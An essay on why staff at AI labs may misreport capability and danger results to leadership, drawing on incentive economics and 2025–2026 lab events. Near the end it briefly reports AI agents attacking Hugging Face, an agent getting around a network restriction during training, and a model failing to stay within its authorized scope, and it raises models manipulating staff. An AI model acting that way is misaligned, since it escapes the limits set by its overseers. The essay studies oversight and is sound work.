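The best-known accusation that an AI lab slanted its results involves Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If each version is good at something different, nobody can use a single model that achieves all the published scores.

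LeCun said chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun added that Zuckerberg then sidelined the whole generative AI organization and that many people had left.

In April 2025, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, had written that claims the company trained Llama 4 on test sets were "simply not true". He and LeCun could both be right, because training a model on the test questions differs from picking the best version for each test. Meta had also disclosed that it used an experimental version of the model on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

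LeCun isn't an ideal witness. He had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach. His published remarks also don't establish what Zuckerberg had been told. Zuckerberg's anger suggests that he hadn't known, but he may have been angry mainly about the embarrassment. Punishing a whole organization gives engineers more reason to stop a colleague from fudging a result, but once someone has done it, it gives them all a reason to keep quiet.

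Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*, surveyed managers of ordinary software projects about what they told senior management. They found that managers slanted their reports 60% of the time, and were twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse. Out of 100 reports, then, about 40 were too optimistic, 20 were too pessimistic and 40 reflected what the manager believed. An executive who marked down all 100 would be wrong to do so for about 60 of them.

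Managers were also sometimes wrong about their own projects. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that only 10% to 15% of the slanted reports were accurate, because a pessimistic slant had cancelled out the manager's own mistake. An incentive scheme that stopped those managers from slanting would have made their reports less accurate. The figures are based on what managers admitted in a survey, so the true rate of slanting may be higher.

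### Making a model look less dangerous

There seems to be no public case of staff at an AI lab knowingly telling leadership that a model was less dangerous than the staff believed. The five revised answers in Anthropic's survey moved in that direction, but Anthropic had asked for the clarifications, and nothing suggests the respondents were hiding their views.

This is weak evidence, because outsiders can catch exaggeration far more easily than understatement. Anyone could download Llama 4 and try it, and complaints about its benchmarks began almost immediately. Nobody outside a lab can rerun a test for dangerous abilities on an unreleased model, and a tester can understate an ability just by not trying very hard to find it. Suppose lab staff exaggerated ten results and understated ten others, and each exaggeration had an 80% chance of being exposed and each understatement a 5% chance. The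 public would hear about roughly eight exaggerations and, most likely, no understatements.

### When the two temptations meet

Most of the theory described so far concerns someone who always wants to lie in the same direction. The tiler, for example, gains only by saying the wall is rotten. Lewis and Sappington (1989), in *Countervailing Incentives in Agency Problems*, studied an agent who is tempted to exaggerate in some situations and to understate in others.

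For example, a factory may have a new machine, which makes parts cheaply but is expensive to maintain, or an old one with the opposite costs. A buyer can't see which machine the factory has.

| Machine | Cost per part | Upkeep | Total for 80 parts | Total for 100 parts | Total for 120 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | $10 | $3,000 | $3,800 | $4,000 | $4,200 |
| Old | $30 | $1,000 | $3,400 | $4,000 | $4,600 |

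If the buyer orders 120 parts and covers whatever costs the factory claims, a factory with a new machine will say it has an old one to gain $400. If she orders 80, a factory with an old machine will say it has a new one, also to gain $400. At 100 parts, neither factory gains by lying.

She can do better still by offering $4,200 for 120 parts to a factory that claims a new machine, and $3,400 for 80 parts to one that claims an old machine. Either factory would lose $400 by lying, so she learns the truth and pays no rent.

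With many kinds of machine in between, she usually can't eliminate the rent, but she can limit it. She orders somewhat less than she would like from factories with low costs per part, which are tempted to exaggerate those costs, and somewhat more than she would like from factories with high costs, which are tempted to understate them. These adjustments conflict in the middle, so she gives a whole range of factories the same order. Factories near the middle of that range earn the least rent. Lewis and Sappington pointed out that a principal may want to create such opposing temptations.

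A lab could try this with compute, although nobody seems to have tested it. Leadership might give a team more compute when it reports a stronger model, but also require more safety testing at the team's expense. The team would take on unnecessary tests if it exaggerated and lose compute if it understated. If these two effects roughly balanced, leadership could get honest reports without leaving the team much slack.

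A capability threshold also tempts teams both to overstate and to understate their results, but more crudely, because the whole burden takes effect at a single score. Suppose a model can score from 0 to 100 on a danger test, and the threshold is 80. Each point a team reports brings it $1,000 in future funding, but a report of 80 or more causes a delay that costs it $30,000. The team can misreport, but a report that is off by d points carries an expected penalty of $100 × d².

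| True score | Report that pays the team most |
|---|---|
| 60 | 65 |
| 70 | 75 |
| 76 | 79 |
| 79 | 79 |
| 85 | 79 |
| 91 | 79 |
| 92 | 97 |

Teams with true scores far below the threshold exaggerate by five points. Every team with a true score from 74 to 91 reports 79. That report is true only for a team that scored 79, and leadership can't tell which team that is. At 92 and above, hiding the score is too risky, so teams accept the delay and exaggerate their scores.

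In this example, nobody reports a score between 80 and 96. A lab with a long record of such reports could look for a cluster of results just under its threshold and a gap just above it. Few labs have tested enough models to see this pattern clearly, though they might find it across the many smaller tests in one evaluation.

The example also suggests where a reward would be useful. Paying every team extra for a high score would only encourage more exaggeration. If the lab instead reimbursed teams for the $30,000 that a delay costs, those whose models score in the 80s would no longer have a reason to hide it. They would go back to exaggerating by five points like everyone else, and a few models with true scores from 75 to 79 would get safeguards they didn't need.

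## Can leadership promise how it will use a report?

Offering to reimburse a team for a delay makes its report more honest only if the team expects leadership to pay. Once leadership has the report, it can often gain by breaking its promise. Every scheme that compensates people for honest reports has this weakness, including Levitt and Snyder's, which works only if leadership resists cancelling projects that it now knows will probably lose money.

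### Good results and higher targets

Soviet planners raised a factory's later targets if it met or beat its current one, so a manager who did well one year made the next year harder, as Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*. Weitzman left this problem out of an earlier analysis of the Soviet bonus formula, but his 1980 paper, *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, treats it as a choice over many periods, in which the manager weighs a higher reward now against higher targets later.

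The same thing can happen to a team in a lab. Say a team earns $20,000 each quarter if its model reaches a target score of 60, plus $1,000 for each point above the target. The team discovers a method that would reach 70, but using it takes extra work that the team wouldn't do for less than $8,000 a quarter. If the target stays at 60, the team gains $2,000 a quarter by using the method. If leadership responds by raising the target to 70, the team has to do the extra work every quarter to keep its $20,000. It would gain $2,000 in the first quarter and lose the equivalent of $8,000 in each later one, so it does better to score 60 and not report the method.

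Both sides would be better off with a fixed target. If the ten extra points are worth $15,000 a quarter to the lab, it gains $5,000 after paying the team's $10,000 bonus. But once the team has shown that it can score 70, leadership can save the bonus by raising the target, and the team can anticipate this.

Laffont and Tirole (1988) argued that such situations are very common inside organizations. Contracts are costly to write and nobody can foresee everything, so companies leave some people discretion, which those people can use to exploit what others have revealed. They emphasize pooling, in which agents who differ in ability produce the same result. If five teams all scored 60, an executive couldn't tell which teams had better methods.

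Bhaskar notes that capitalist firms run into the problem when they install new equipment, because at first neither the firm nor its workers know how fast the work should go. AI tools put engineers in a similar position. An engineer who finishes a week's task in a day can either keep quiet or tell her manager and get five tasks the next week.

Experiments suggest that competition for workers reduces the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects when workers and firms had no alternative partners, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favored the firms or the workers. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) showed that the tests researchers had been using can detect a ratchet effect where there is none.

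AI engineers can often get offers from rival labs, so leadership can't freely raise the targets of those who produce good results. These offers may give less protection to someone who reports bad news. A rival will want the engineer who found a better training method, but it may be less eager to hire one known for delaying launches. Danger testing can also have a ratchet effect, because once a team volunteers a new test, leadership may require it for every later model.

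Leadership has more reason to keep its promises when other teams can see whether it does. In the example above, breaking the promise to one team saves the lab $10,000 a quarter. If nine similar teams then start hiding their own methods, the lab loses $45,000 a quarter. But only a few people may know about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, or what leadership promised the person who reported it, so most of the company may never find out if leadership breaks that promise.

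### What a report can convey without a promise

If leadership promises nothing, it will read each report and then do whatever it thinks best. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in this case a better-informed person will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Economists call such reports cheap talk, because the speaker faces no penalty for what he says and the listener can't check it.

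In the standard example, applied here to a lab, a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Leadership wants the safeguards to match the danger exactly, while the team wants them 0.05 lighter. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the safeguards it wants and the ones it gets.

This disagreement makes exact figures unreliable. If leadership believed every number, a team whose model had a danger of 0.60 would report 0.55. Leadership would learn to add 0.05, so the team would report 0.50, and so on until the numbers meant nothing. Broad categories can still be informative, because a team that reported too low a category would usually get much lighter safeguards than even it wanted.

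The number of possible categories depends on the size of the disagreement. Dean (2017) derives this step by step in *Cheap Talk*. A team whose model lies on the border between two categories has to be indifferent between leadership's responses to them. This makes each category wider than the one above it by four times the disagreement, or 0.2 here. Three categories fit on the scale because their extra widths of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 add up to 0.6. A fourth would bring the total to 1.2, which is more than the length of the scale.

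| What the team reports | True danger | Safeguards leadership chooses |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |

A harmless model and one with a danger of 0.5 both get a "low" report. Reports of high danger are more precise, because a team that wants light safeguards is easier to believe when it asks for heavy ones. If the disagreement were 0.25 or more, the second category would have to be at least 1.0 wider than the first, so two categories would not fit and leadership would learn nothing from the report.

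Reports can become worthless even when staff and leadership agree about everything. If leadership ignores the reports, staff have no reason to write them carefully, and leadership then has no reason to start reading them. Dean calls this babbling and points out that the theory can never rule it out.

In experiments, people reveal more than the theory usually predicts. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), a worker reported to a manager which of four situations they were in, and the manager then chose a project. In three situations, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid her 120 and the worker 10, while the worker's best project reversed those payoffs. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it when they clashed.

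The researchers suspect that a modest number of trusting managers helped. If some managers take messages at face value, even a calculating worker has a reason to keep his messages meaningful when he wants the manager to understand him.

Leadership and engineers at an AI lab presumably agree about what to do with most test results. A manager who checked a hundred routine reports and found them all honest could still be wrong to trust the next one if it was the first that could delay a launch.

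### Letting the team decide

Leadership could avoid having to interpret reports by letting the people who write them decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better by delegating the decision than by asking for a report, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with her uncertainty. If a team wants safeguards 0.05 lighter than leadership does, it will always set them 0.05 too light, for a loss of 0.0025. If leadership instead decides using the best possible report, its average loss is about 0.016, or a typical error of about 0.13.

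| Disagreement | Categories a report can convey | Leadership's average loss with the best report | Leadership's loss if the team decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At 0.30, leadership would do better to ignore the team and set medium safeguards for every model.

Executives at a lab would probably want to let the team decide but keep a veto. Dessein found that a veto typically makes the principal (here, leadership) worse off unless its conflict of interest with the agent (the team) is extreme. A team that expects a veto has a reason to propose whatever will get past it, so its proposal leaves out some of the information leadership hoped to use.

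The advantage of delegation also depends on leadership having many possible responses. *Accept or Reject* considers a principal who can only say yes or no and has no information of her own. In that setting, an informative recommendation leads to the same outcome as letting the agent decide. For example, a model's risk of causing an incident might be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40%. Leadership would hold back any model with a risk above 15%, while the team would hold back only those above 25%. The team recommends release whenever the risk is below 25%. Those models have an average risk of 12.5%, which is below leadership's limit, so leadership accepts the recommendation. It therefore releases the same models the team would, including those with risks between 15% and 25%, which it would have stopped had it known their risk.

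In this example, leadership has the right to decide, but the team effectively controls the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the first formal authority and the second real authority. A boss can overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their goals aren't too far apart, she will approve his proposal for fear of choosing something worse. She is even more likely to do this when she is overworked or facing an urgent deadline. An executive who reads only the four-page summary of a long risk report has given its drafters a lot of real authority.

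Aghion and Tirole also explained why giving people formal authority can lead them to find out more. For example, suppose an evaluator could work out the best repair for a faulty safeguard, but the effort would cost her the equivalent of $6,000. Having her favorite repair adopted is worth $10,000 to her. There is an even chance that leadership will study the problem itself and impose its own favorite, which is worth $6,000 to her on average. If neither studies it, nothing gets done.

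If leadership keeps the decision, her work changes the outcome only half the time, so it is worth $5,000 to her and she doesn't do it. If the decision is hers, she gets $10,000 by doing the work and $3,000 on average by waiting for leadership to suggest something, so the work is worth $7,000 to her and she does it.

In their model, an agent whose goals are far enough from the principal's tells her less when she holds formal authority, because he worries about what she will do once she is well informed. If the two have similar goals, he may tell her more.

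Managers don't always delegate when the theory recommends it. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment, managers often kept the decision, and how closely their interests matched the workers' had no consistent effect on whether they delegated. Those who did delegate used their information about the conflict more sensibly, giving workers fewer projects to choose from when a clash was more likely.

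An obvious objection to delegation in an AI lab is that engineers may want the wrong level of safeguards. But the table shows leadership's losses, and leadership may itself prefer lighter safeguards than the public does. Suppose the public wants safeguards to match the danger, while leadership wants them 0.20 lighter. The next table shows the public's average loss under the same squared measure.

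| What the team wants | Public's loss if leadership acts on the best report | Public's loss if the team decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards 0.05 lighter than leadership wants | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| Safeguards 0.05 heavier than leadership wants | 0.056 | 0.023 |

The public gains if leadership hands the decision to a team that is more cautious than leadership, but can lose if the team is more eager to launch. The people who know a model best are often its builders, and they may well be the eager ones. Separate evaluators may be more cautious, but cautious people don't all want the same thing, as the disagreement among Mills's sources showed. The lab's executives would have to choose which of them to put in charge.

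### Limiting what a report can trigger

Leadership that can't promise exactly how it will use a report may still be able to rule out some responses. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) gives the example of university tenure. A university commits to either promoting a lecturer or letting her go after a fixed period, though it doesn't promise to follow her department's recommendation. It can't delay the decision or offer her a raise without tenure.

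A lab could likewise fix a small number of safeguard packages in advance. In the example with a disagreement of 0.05, leadership does best with ten levels, spaced roughly 0.1 apart. Its average loss is then about 0.003, nearly as low as when the team decides. With a disagreement of 0.25, leadership would learn nothing from a report alone, but fixing two levels reduces its average loss to 0.048, compared with 0.063 when the team decides.

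If two levels are close together, leadership will be tempted to choose the heavier one when the team recommends the lighter, and the team will adjust its report accordingly. Kolotilin and colleagues found that leadership may do better with fewer levels than it could credibly commit to.

The promise is hard to keep because the fixed levels have to be lighter than leadership will want once it has read the report. With a disagreement of 0.25, the two safeguard levels are 0.31 and 0.69, and the team asks for the heavier one only when the danger is above 0.75. Leadership then knows that the danger averages 0.875 and would like safeguards at that level, but it has promised to go no higher than 0.69. The team is willing to report high danger partly because leadership can't respond as strongly as it would like.

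A promise never to use the strongest safeguards may be acceptable for small hazards, but nobody should want a lab to make that promise about a model that could help someone make a weapon. When the disagreement is only 0.05, the promise gives up much less, because the heaviest level still allowed is about 0.95. A lab could instead restrict its milder options. If the team chooses the level but can't go below a minimum of 0.25, leadership's loss at a disagreement of 0.25 falls from 0.063 to 0.042.

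Kolotilin and colleagues note that some organizations adjust their software so that managers can't take certain actions, such as trading a product at certain prices. A lab could build its release system so that nobody can launch a model without a second team's approval. An executive could still order engineers to change the system, but more people would see her do it.

Giving staff control over some decisions may also improve their reports. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) models a principal who gives an agent control over one of two related activities. If the activities are complementary, so that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile, the agent communicates better, sometimes enough to make up for the principal's loss of control. If they are substitutes, the agent communicates worse, and sharing control is never best.

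A wider release makes good monitoring more valuable, so leadership might let a safety team control monitoring while still deciding how widely to release. Splitting control of monitoring and delay between them would be riskier if a longer delay is meant to make heavy monitoring unnecessary.

### Reports that don't stop the work

A lab can also require staff to report abilities at thresholds well below those for pausing work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each predetermined increase in the computing used for a model, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list.

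Setting the reporting threshold below the threshold for a delay gives leadership time to investigate before anyone has much reason to lie. In the earlier example with a delay threshold of 80, every team with a true score from 80 to 91 reported 79 to avoid a $30,000 delay. Suppose the lab added a reporting threshold at 60, above which a second team repeats the test, and that this made misreporting five times as costly. Only teams with true scores from 80 to 85 would still report 79.

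The promise works only if leadership doesn't treat a score of 65 as a reason for delay. If it does even once, teams will assume the real pause threshold is 60 and start reporting 59.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a dissent channel that has to resolve disagreements. At some US agencies, employees can use such channels to tell leaders about objections, but leaders have little obligation to respond. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by having a three-person panel review an employee's objection, ideally with experts from outside her chain of command. She can appeal if she thinks the panel hasn't dealt with her concerns. In the AI project, a surrogate could argue an employee's case to keep her anonymous.

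Leadership can more easily keep a promise to answer an objection than a promise to accept it. It gives up little by answering, even when the objection is wrong, and the person who objected can tell whether she got an answer. She may get a thorough answer that changes nothing, but she would know why. The employees who warned OpenAI about monitoring apparently felt they lacked that explanation.

The most ambitious proposal would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. A designated senior colleague would carry out the instruction and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might then have an hour to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat looked credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses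 would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say.

Toyota gives its factory workers a similar right. Anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a quality or safety problem. Construction and manufacturing companies often let employees stop work they consider dangerous.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could sabotage a project by abusing the right to call a halt. She suggests that staff could instead request a pause, which a risk team would have to review quickly, but she worries that this might be too slow in an emergency. Keeping halts short limits the damage. If 200 engineers each stopped a run by mistake once every five years, and each halt lasted an hour, the lab would lose 40 hours a year, plus the time needed to restart. An engineer who had to convince executives before stopping anything might hesitate over a doubtful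 result. If she could halt the run for an hour, colleagues could examine the result with her.

The labs' published procedures give staff ways to object, but no individual right to stop a training run. Engineers may be able to stop one anyway, since doing so is technically simple, but they may not know whether their employer will support them afterwards.

Hastings-Woodhouse expects competition to undermine private companies' safeguards, and thinks a single government project could set its pause thresholds without that pressure. The board of the country's only project could wait for better evidence without losing customers to a domestic rival. An AI company's board can adopt the same rules, but its executives will be under pressure to make exceptions when a competitor is about to launch.

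### What the labs did in 2026

Anthropic's policy once implied a commitment to pause if its models' abilities outran its evidence that they were safe, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. By September 2025, she notes, the policy already allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

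The change made a report of danger less likely to stop the work. This made honesty less risky for an engineer who feared losing her project, but it gave an evaluator who wanted a dangerous model stopped less reason to report. Both also learned that the company would rewrite a major commitment. If leadership then promised them immunity or protected compute, they might reasonably wonder how long that promise would last. But a pledge that ignores competitors may never have been believable, and staff may put more trust in a weaker one that the company can realistically keep.

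Both companies later paused some training anyway. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around a network restriction during training, OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause its most capable models' other training with tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

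The summer pauses suggest that reporting a problem may delay a team's project by a few weeks rather than end it, which should make it easier to speak up. They also show that leadership will stop expensive work. But OpenAI's pauses followed actual incidents, so they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to an engineer who only suspects a problem. A pause that affects many teams could also make her unpopular with colleagues who had nothing to do with her finding.

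OpenAI's decision in September to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that internal findings can change a launch. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. An evaluator at OpenAI could conclude that bad results influence decisions, but that same influence could discourage an engineer who had spent months on the model from reporting another bad result. Whether she reports it may depend on how OpenAI treated the team afterwards, including its bonuses, compute and next assignment, which outsiders can't easily see.

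Hard decisions like this should affect staff's trust more than easy ones. Suppose an engineer thinks leadership is equally likely to be reliable, always keeping its promises, or unreliable, keeping 60% of easy promises and 10% of hard ones. If she sees it keep three easy promises, she should put the chance that it is reliable at 82%. If she sees it keep one hard promise, she should put it at 91%. If she sees it break any promise, she should conclude that it is unreliable.

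Anthropic's pause on general releases in late November was different because, according to its chief executive, no incident prompted it. The pause and the delay to the company's next training run suggest that Anthropic will make large sacrifices before anything goes wrong. They also give engineers who enjoy training models a clearer idea of what they might lose if their findings contribute to such a decision.

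Mills reports a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If leadership responded to a dangerous model by keeping it internal, its builders could continue to work with it, so they would have less reason to hide what they found. But as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Anthropic has also become a public company, and its chief executive repeated his call to pace AI development when its shares were listed on Nasdaq. Shareholders can now see how a delay affects the share price, but not the value of the honest reports the company might lose by breaking its word to staff. The release pause was only days old in early December, so Anthropic had not yet shown whether it would maintain the pause if a competitor launched something better.
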